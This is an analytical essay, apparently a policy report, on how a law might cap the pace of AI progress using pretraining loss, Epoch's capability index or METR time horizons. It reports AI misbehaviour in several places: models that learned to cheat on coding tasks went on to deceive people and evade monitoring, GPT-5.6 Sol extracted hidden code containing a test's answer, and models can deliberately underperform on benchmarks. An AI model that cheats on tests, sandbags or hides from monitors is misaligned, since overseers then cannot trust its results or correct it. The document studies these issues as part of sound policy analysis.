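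If the same held at the leading companies, a three-year law that froze the loss would still let the index rise by about 21 points, instead of 40. That is roughly half speed, which might be what a legislature wanted. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies, especially under a cap. They would probably put more effort into later training once they could no longer improve pretraining, which would make the slowdown smaller. But later training may eventually need a better pretrained model to build on, and then the slowdown would be larger.

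#### A company can raise its loss on purpose

Changes to the training method or the format of the test can raise the loss without making the model weaker. Kaplan thinks a company could avoid the limit this way while giving up almost nothing.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to every token that contains the letter. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, and any limit on how low loss may go would permit the model.

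Auditors would notice an infinite loss, but a company could raise the loss by a smaller amount. Suppose it trains its model to give a probability of one in a million to a token that makes up 1 percent of the test text. This adds about 0.13 to the average loss, so a model that would otherwise score 0.76 scores 0.89, not far from GPT-4's score. The company could later train the model to use the token normally.

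An auditor could find this trick by looking at the loss on each token separately. Larsen and colleagues would also have auditors read the company's training code and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. They are less sure what to do about changes with an innocent explanation, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once or using data that happens to make it worse at the test text. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks the loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures.

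Under a limit on loss, companies would no longer cheat in the familiar way, by training on the test text, because that would lower their loss and bring them closer to the limit. They would have more reason to leave similar text out of their training data.

#### A limit might favor riskier training

Kaplan's third objection is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning. "That may be a more dangerous path," The Rupture Brief quotes him as writing. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text, but in reinforcement learning it learns whatever earns rewards, including ways of cheating that the designers failed to rule out. Anthropic has thousands of simulated environments in which its models practice tasks through reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技, the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

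*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a column on the Chinese site Sina, cites Anthropic research from November 2025. In that research, models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in situations they had not been trained on.

This is evidence that reinforcement learning can go wrong, and Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate the flaws in its own training. But it doesn't show that a loss limit would make AI more dangerous overall. Companies already do as much reinforcement learning as they find worthwhile, so any added danger depends on how much more they would do under a limit. Reinforcement learning is also slow. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model learns a thousand to a million times less information per hour from it than from pretraining.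 In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may work on a task for hours and learn only whether it succeeded. If companies had to rely on reinforcement learning, they might well take more risks per step and still advance more slowly.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about how far that method could go. They find it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably build even more capable ones under the same loss limit.

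### Overhang

A loss limit prohibits a company from training a better predictor, but not from researching how to train one. While the limit is in place, its researchers can keep testing ideas in small experiments, and the company can apply all of them in its first large run after the limit ends. This stored-up progress is called an overhang.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss would fall by 0.05 a year without a limit, and a law freezes it at 0.76 for three years. If research continues at full speed, the first model after the freeze could reach 0.61. If research goes half as fast because nobody can test ideas at full scale, that model could reach about 0.69. Either way, most of the change would arrive within a single training run of a few months. Courts and labor markets would have had three years to prepare, but with little change to react to during that time.

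OpenAI's figures may include an example. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a simple explanation for the sudden drop in loss in 2026. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated ideas and then used the extra compute it had acquired during those years. Gw isn't certain of this explanation but calls it the hypothesis to beat. If it is right, the two years in which OpenAI couldn't improve its pretraining had much the same effect as a temporary limit, and its loss then fell seven times as fast.

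An overhang also creates a risk that another company or country will steal the unused methods, or that a company will break the agreement and catch up quickly. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman gives this as a reason to limit AI research and not just the models that companies train. He adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which is a problem for any limit that lasts until a milestone is reached.

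Larsen and colleagues take the overhang seriously but still favor a loss limit, for reasons that would apply to many pacing rules. Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. Companies that move compute from research to customers can move it back, and companies that delay using finished models accumulate unused ones. A loss limit creates somewhat less overhang than a cap on all capabilities would, because later training can continue. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained before it. Regulators could also relax the limit gradually, which might prevent the sudden jump. In the example above, a limit that fell by 0.05 a year after the freeze would take three years to reach 0.61.

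They answer the other objections similarly. They expect people to notice blatant gaming and improve the standard, and they see the gap after pretraining as a reason to add more limits. A weak standard could do harm if it replaced a better one, but they think it would more likely make the next one easier to agree on. They would still prefer other forms of pacing, and would like this one much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

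Their argument depends on their belief that AI should slow down now. A legislature that shared this belief could accept a crude limit and improve it later. A legislature that only wanted AI to advance at a particular speed would have more reason to worry, because it couldn't know how large a later jump the limit was making possible.

### What a loss limit would have shown from 2023 to 2025

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of about 0.91. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, was little better by this measure. A legislature that tracked OpenAI's loss under a three-year law starting in March 2023 would have seen almost no change, apart from a modest improvement with GPT-4.5. It would also have needed OpenAI's cooperation, since the company kept the figures private until November 2026.

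During those years, OpenAI turned its models from chatbots into systems that could reason through a problem at length. Between GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's capability index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002, about its average monthly drop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and linked it to reasoning models.

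The acceleration came mostly from OpenAI, whose loss barely moved. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) separated the trend by company and found that OpenAI's accelerated in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025.

The loss also did not measure what legislatures and courts were responding to. Hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots. The EU agreed on its AI Act, California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another, and book authors sued Anthropic and settled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. None of this required a better pretrained model. People found uses for the models they had, and companies made those models cheaper and more helpful.

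A working limit would have done little better. Suppose a rule in force since GPT-4's release had allowed the loss to fall by 0.011 a year, half its average rate. By February 2025 the lowest loss allowed would have been about 0.889. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876, so OpenAI would have had to hold it back for about another year. But o1 and o3 would have been well within the limit, so the rule would have delayed the less capable model without delaying the reasoning models.

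The same rule would have been much more restrictive in 2026. The limit would have been about 0.877 in March, just as OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply, and models with a loss below 0.80 would have been illegal for years. Pachocki associates those models with the large advances in computer security and mathematics, so the rule would have caught an important change. But it would have given little warning. The mathematical results appeared almost as soon as OpenAI started using the model at 0.76, while a three-year law needs 36 months of warning.

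## Benchmark scores and combined capability indices

A limit on pretraining loss would have missed most of the progress that came with OpenAI's reasoning models. A legislature could instead limit benchmark scores, which are usually the percentage of problems a model gets right. These scores can reflect improvements from any stage of training. Outsiders with access to a model can also run the benchmark themselves, so they don't have to trust the company's figures.

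### The life of MMLU

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a test from 2020 with questions on subjects from genetics to international law. A model that guesses at random scores 25 percent. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3 had the best score in 2020, 43.9 percent. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7 percent in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93 percent without cheating. Researchers call such a test saturated, and AI companies have stopped reporting their scores on it.

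Suppose a three-year law starting in March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, had limited the rise in the best MMLU score to 5 points a year. It would have allowed 15 points of progress in total, but GPT-4 was already within 7 points of the practical maximum. The limit would never have stopped anything, even though chatbots turned into reasoning models during those years.

A legislature could switch to a harder test, such as Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4 percent in early 2025 to 44.7 percent by April 2026. But benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. If a law takes three years to go from drafting to taking effect, models will probably have saturated the test its drafters chose by the time it applies.

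Even while a test is in use, its scores are a poor measure of how far a model has improved. A model that goes from 50 to 60 percent removes a fifth of its errors, while one that goes from 88 to 98 percent removes five sixths. It would be odd to call these two 10-point gains equal improvements.

### How an index avoids the ceiling

An index can avoid the ceiling by using item response theory. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form, the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the test taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. The method is useful when different models have taken different tests. It adds little when every model has taken the same test. On one dataset, the paper found a correlation of 0.99 between Rasch ability and the plain average score.

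The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which says how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score p follows an S-curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores near zero, and one far above it scores near 100 percent. Rearranged, the formula gives the logarithm of the odds of success:

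ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)

For example, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5 nano at 8 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and GPT-5 mini, on a medium setting, at 19 percent. The log-odds of these scores are −2.44 and −1.45, a gap of 0.99. Because both models took the same test, its difficulty cancels out, and the gap equals α times the difference in capability. Their capabilities on the index are 138.8 and 142.0, so α would be about 0.315 if both models lay exactly on the curve. FrontierMath's difficulty, the capability at which a model solves half the problems, would then be 146.6.

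GPT-5 mini also scored 78 percent on an easier mathematics test, which is a log-odds of +1.27. If that test had the same slope, its difficulty would be 138.0. A third model that took only the easier test and scored 50 percent would also be at 138.0, just below GPT-5 nano. It can be placed on the same scale without a FrontierMath score because GPT-5 mini took both tests. The real calculation does this for all models and tests at once, and lets the slopes differ.

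Under this formula, equal gains in benchmark score can require different gains in capability. At this slope, going from 50 to 60 percent takes 1.3 points of capability, and going from 88 to 98 percent takes 6.

The index has no maximum, because harder tests can take over as models approach the top scores on older ones, but someone has to keep writing those tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

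### What a point means

Epoch AI sets the scale of its capability index by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, which was also the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That gap is about 12 points on the current scale. If a law forbade companies to build a model "twice as capable" as GPT-5, the limit would be a score of 300 today, but it would correspond to a different level of capability if Epoch AI moved the scale's zero point.

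A limit of 10 points a year lets the best model advance each year by half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A careful drafter would define the limit by that distance instead of in points, because Epoch AI says it may revisit the scale's two anchors.

That meaning depends on the S-curve. A curve with a different shape could keep the models in the same order but space them differently. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about need not rise in a straight line with the index.

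### How fast the top score rises

To find out whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI took the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and chose the one with the smallest errors, which was April 8, 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90 percent acceleration.

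The estimate rests on only 17 data points. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation on randomly resampled data, the 90 percent interval for the speedup ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024. By one standard measure, two lines fit better than a single line in 90 percent of the resamples. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but its size and date are much less certain. Epoch AI did not test whether a smooth curve would fit better than a sudden break.

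The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI noted in its April 2026 follow-up report that the measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. On the fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Companies have not focused their training on that kind of problem.

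With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier models. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, passing GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The trend line projected 168 for that week, with a 90 percent interval from 164.5 to 174. The new score is at the top of that interval, though Bogaart and colleagues note that it is one data point.

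That interval is almost 10 points wide, which is more than eight months of progress. A company knows more about its own next model than a trend line shows, but a limit in points is still harder to obey than one in compute or loss.

At 14 points a year, the top score would rise by 42 points during a three-year law, and a rule that halved the pace would allow 21. Suppose a legislature had adopted such a rule in April 2024, just as progress sped up, and based it on the old rate of 8.3 points a year. The rule would have allowed companies 4.2 points a year, about a quarter of the new rate, and OpenAI's o1 would have used up the whole three-year allowance within nine months.

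An index might warn a regulator when AI progress speeds up. In simulations, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reliably detected a twofold speedup within two to three months. Epoch AI's estimate of the 2024 acceleration used data from as late as 20 months after the acceleration began. An analyst who already suspected a break would have needed less time, but the simulations had a single clean break, which real data may not have.

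### A rule in index points

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on November 19, 2026, calls on AI companies to commit to spending a quarter of their compute on safety by the time models reach 205 points on the index, and more after that. The rule has no time period, so it isn't a pacing rule in itself, but it attaches a concrete duty to a number on the index, and the post explains where that number comes from.

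The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The 205 comes from comparing Chernobyl, which caused about $700 billion in damage, with the most damaging AI attack so far. In ptd's view, that attack is the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost $3 billion to $6 billion when the best public model scored 169. Chernobyl's damage was 156 times $4.5 billion, the middle of that range, which is 7.3 doublings. If danger doubles every 5 points, an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl becomes possible 36 points above 169, at 205.

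The 5-point figure is based on the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. ptd assumes that each doubling of the time horizon doubles the danger, an assumption it calls "heavily simplified and inaccurate".

The first half of the assumption used to hold. Epoch AI's tables list GPT-4 at 126 points with a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-5 at 150 points with 137 minutes, which is 4.7 doublings in 24 points, or 5.2 points per doubling. Claude Opus 4.5, however, had the same index score as GPT-5 and twice its time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155, and Lee gives time horizons of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 3 hours for GPT-5, which is two doublings in 5 points. The evidence for a change is weak, because the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and a true value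 near 5 hours would be compatible with the old conversion. Still, anyone who uses the conversion in 2026 has to justify it again.

The proposal doesn't support the second half, that a model able to do tasks twice as long is twice as dangerous. The damage from an attack also depends on who has access to the model, how good the defenses are and how much money is in the target's accounts. One hack and one nuclear accident can't establish a rate. The table shows that the threshold is very sensitive to that rate, on the assumption that the top score keeps rising by 14 points a year from 174.

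| Points per doubling of danger | Score at which an AI disaster matches Chernobyl | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 187 | Autumn 2027 |
| 5 | 205 | Early 2029 |
| 10 | 242 | Autumn 2031 |

The assumption is testable. If danger doubles every 5 points, then at 14 points a year it grows sevenfold a year, and losses from the worst AI attacks should grow about as fast.

ptd doesn't think 25 percent is enough, especially so close to 210, where one forecasting model places AI that outperforms top human experts. The case for the proposal is political: companies might accept it, and it would set a precedent for stricter rules. ptd wants voluntary commitments, if necessary with government pressure, and for this threshold that is probably the only route fast enough. A three-year law proposed in December 2026 would take effect about ten months after models passed 205.

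### What else moves a score

A score can change for reasons unrelated to ability, such as contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test questions. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured how much contamination matters for an index much like Epoch AI's. Zhu used benchmark scores to estimate the quality of AI models, then tracked the price of AI at constant quality. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the models' ranking (the two versions had a correlation of 0.998), but it moved the price trend by 0.49 log points a year, when the measured decline was 0.73. The distances between models changed even though their order barely did, and a limit in points per year depends on those distances.

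Companies can also train for particular tests without using the questions themselves, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this inflates some scores. To counter selective publication, it runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October. It verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

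A legal limit on benchmark scores would give companies a reason to make their models score low. Item response theory offers some protection, because a model that can answer hard questions should also answer easy ones, and a clumsy attempt to fail disturbs that pattern. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, and showed that it can detect naive underperformance. A model that consistently imitated a weaker one would be harder to catch. They also found that about ten well-chosen questions could replace several of the full benchmarks, at 1 to 3 percent of the cost. A regulator could therefore keep a large secret pool of questions and ask each model only a few.

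#### Whose index?

The choice of benchmarks can decide which company breaks the law. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives separate scores by subject:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

A limit of 165 on the overall index would have stopped OpenAI's model and permitted Anthropic's, while the same limit on the software index would have done the reverse. A legislature worried about automated AI research might well prefer the software index. OpenAI might well prefer it too, because that limit would have permitted its model.

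A model's score also depends on who calculates it. Anthropic has calculated ECI scores for Claude Mythos Preview and earlier models partly from its own internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A model could therefore exceed a limit under one calculation but not the other.

Even on a single index, a model's score can change after its release, because Epoch AI recalculates all scores together when new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra's score went from 166 to 169, the equivalent of more than two months of progress at the current rate. Epoch AI also replaced its statistical method in November, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) announced. This moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. The new method also lets Epoch AI state probabilities, such as a 72 percent chance that GPT-6 Astra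 is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A law could use these probabilities and forbid a model only if it were, say, 90 percent likely to be over the limit.

The new method also has a weakness, which Tim H (2026) identified within a week in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The log-odds of a perfect score are infinite, so a statistician has to replace 100 percent with a slightly lower score. Choosing 99.9 percent instead of 99 percent raises the log-odds by 2.3, which corresponds to 7 points on that test at the slope in the example above. The effect on the whole index is smaller because each model takes several tests, but it grows as models get more perfect scores.

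Epoch AI is a private research group, and researchers from Google DeepMind funded and took part in the work behind the index, though this is not evidence of bias. A law that referred only to "the ECI" would let Epoch AI change the legal limit by adding a benchmark. A legislature could prevent this by freezing the tests and the method in the statute, but models would then come to score near the maximum on the frozen index, as they did on MMLU.

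### Ten points, seen from outside

A ten-point rise currently takes about nine months. It is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to o3.

Legislators have reacted strongly to AI when the index barely moved. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 helped bring general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act. It ran on a version of GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March of that year and scores at 119. The change in November was that anyone could use such a model for free. Claude Mythos Preview did alarm policymakers because of its ability at hacking, but a general index averages hacking with everything else.

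The score would be even less useful to a judge. The ruling on pirated books in *Bartz v. Anthropic* would have been the same if Claude had scored ten points higher. A plaintiff might cite a high score to argue that a company should have foreseen some harm, but would still have to show that the harm occurred.

An employer cares whether a model can do a particular task reliably. On tasks with the slope from the FrontierMath example, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success by 23. A success rate of 1 percent would rise to 19 percent, which is still too low for most purposes. A success rate of 50 percent would rise to 96 percent, and the employer might hand over the work. The same gain could therefore transform one occupation and leave another unchanged, depending on how many of each occupation's tasks are near the point where the model becomes reliable enough to use.

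There is little direct evidence on where that threshold lies. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart summarize the verdict on whether AI could automate the organization as "not yet", though the best models at the time were far above GPT-5's 150 points. On November 17, Epoch AI followed this by testing six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real Epoch work. If employers in other industries gave each new model the same tasks, drafters could start to estimate how many points separate a model that fails at a job from one that can do it.

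## The length of tasks AI can complete

Employers plan and pay for work by the hour, and METR uses the same unit to measure the length of tasks AI can complete. A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model takes. A model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The easiest take a few seconds, such as finding which of four files contains a certain kind of program. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a piece of financial software run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

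They then timed people doing the tasks. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted the longer tasks, and METR's own staff did the shortest ones. The 800 or so attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow person can't distort much. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable timing.

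Next, 13 AI models attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the chance of success p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50 percent. This is the S-curve of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. Rearranged, the formula gives the odds of success:

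p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, and 59 divided by 15 is 3.9, so β is close to 1 and doubling a task's length roughly halves the odds of success. The success rate is therefore about 33 percent on a two-hour task, where the odds are 59 to 120, and about 11 percent on an eight-hour task. An employer who needed a 99 percent success rate could give the model only tasks of up to about 36 seconds, if the curve holds that far. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

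Across all the models, the 80 percent horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, but the two doubled at almost exactly the same rate. A rule could therefore use either horizon to limit doublings, but a limit in hours has to specify the success rate.

### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025 (with a 95 percent interval of 171 to 249 days). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks and gave shorter doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

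Part of this speedup came from the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days. On the new tasks, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, from 2.3 hours to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably measure a slightly different quantity.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
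| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows are from January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. The figure for Opus 4.6 is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the figure for Mythos Preview is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

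By the time METR tested Mythos Preview, the models had become too capable for the test to measure reliably. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even below 16 hours, the human times are uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest.

METR's November 20 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

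#### How far to trust the numbers

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR happens to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the ratios between models will hardly change. According to METR (2026), the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is often a factor of two in either direction.

ErnestScribbler (2026), an outside analyst, reached a similar conclusion about the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, after recalculating the results to account for METR knowing those times only roughly. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried and failed lengthened them by 28 to 47 percent.

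ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, METR's times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary professional would need, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's figures show.

### The three-year law in doublings

The table starts from a horizon of one 40-hour week and counts 167 working hours to a month.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Growth | Horizon at the end |
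|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2 | 4× | about 1 month |
| 7 months (2019 to early 2025) | 5.1 | 35× | about 8.5 months |
| 4 months | 9 | 512× | about 10 years |
| 3.6 months (latest) | 10 | 1,024× | about 20 years |

To limit AI to two doublings during a three-year law, a legislature would have to allow only one every 18 months, a fifth of the current pace. At the current pace, companies would use up both doublings in about seven months. Half the current pace would be one doubling every 7.2 months, which is nearly the rate from 2019 to early 2025, a period few people thought of as a slowdown.

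The last column shouldn't be taken too literally, because nobody has a ten-year task to test a model on, and human projects of that length involve many people. Measurement may fail even before tasks get that long. METR counts only tasks that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces, so hiring more people doesn't make them much faster to time. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, by early 2028 a task at the horizon will take one person longer than 3.6 months, so the horizon will double before that person finishes. At that point, a three-year law proposed now would not yet be in force, and METR would have to start relying mostly on estimated times.

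In the past, though, this unit would have captured progress that pretraining loss missed. Suppose a law had allowed the horizon to double every 18 months from GPT-4's release in March 2023. The limit would have been about 8.5 minutes when Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025 with a horizon of an hour. It would have stopped that model and, two months later, o3, which a limit on loss would have let through. By early 2026 the limit would have reached 14 minutes, and Opus 4.6's horizon would have been about 50 times that.

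Enforcing such a rule at today's lengths would be much harder. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than the rule would allow in three years. A company accused of breaking the limit could cite the bottom of the interval, while the regulator could cite the top. The regulator would do better to test each new model and a fixed reference model on the same tasks and limit the ratio of their task lengths, since much of the error would cancel out.

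Companies would also have trouble planning around a limit in hours, because time horizons are hard to forecast. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks with a horizon of 12 hours, and by March Cotra had called the forecast much too conservative.

#### Cheating, in both directions

When METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

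If METR counts attempts in which the model cheated as successes, it credits the model with work it didn't do. If it counts them as failures, the measured horizon may be too short, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. A company that wants to impress customers prefers the first method, but a company close to a legal limit would prefer the second and would have little reason to train its model to stop cheating on the test.

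### The argument from working time

Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon as an intuitive measure that compares AI with people directly. This suggests an argument with four premises for using it in a pacing rule.

1. Institutions, above all labor markets, have to adjust when AI changes the work that people do.
2. A model's time horizon shows how long a piece of real work it can take over.
3. Length is what makes work difficult for AI, so each doubling is an equal step.
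4. Once a model can do a piece of work, employers hand it over.

If all four are true, capping the number of doublings limits how much change institutions have to absorb, and no other unit of capability corresponds as closely to the change they notice.

The opening premise holds for labor markets but less well for courts, which wait for an injury before acting. Working time is also easier to explain to a legislator than index points. OpenAI uses it for its own goals. In September it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But an intuitive unit can still mislead people. People have often misinterpreted METR's chart, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarized in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot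 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

#### Whether test tasks resemble real work

Most of METR's tasks involve software, but its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. The horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Suppose the horizon in some office job is 1/64 of the horizon in software. Six doublings would bring it to today's software level, which would take under two years at the current pace but nine years at one doubling every 18 months. A limit on doublings could therefore protect people in that job quite well, as long as the horizons in the two fields double at the same rate.

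The tasks are also less messy than real jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After adjusting for length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates had risen equally fast on the messier and the cleaner tasks, which gives some support for using the trend, but even the messier half was far less messy than writing a research paper.

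For its November update, METR gave AI models some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's task lengths also depend on whose time it measures. The people it timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. When METR compared contractors with the regular maintainers of its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer five hours would take an experienced colleague between 17 minutes and an hour, and an employer deciding whether to replace that colleague cares about how long the colleague takes.

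Recent data from OpenAI suggest how much this matters. In November the company published a second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, on its researchers' delegation of real tasks to AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. That implies a 50 percent horizon of a few hours at most, whereas METR's new test gives about a week.

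*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even larger gap at 80 percent success. For the same models, METR-style estimates are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's own work and 41 times the horizon in Google's. Naam derived those estimates from scores on Epoch AI's index, not from METR's measurements, so the exact ratios are doubtful. An 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could have completed as written. If a fifth of the requests were like that, even a perfect model could barely reach 80 percent at any length.

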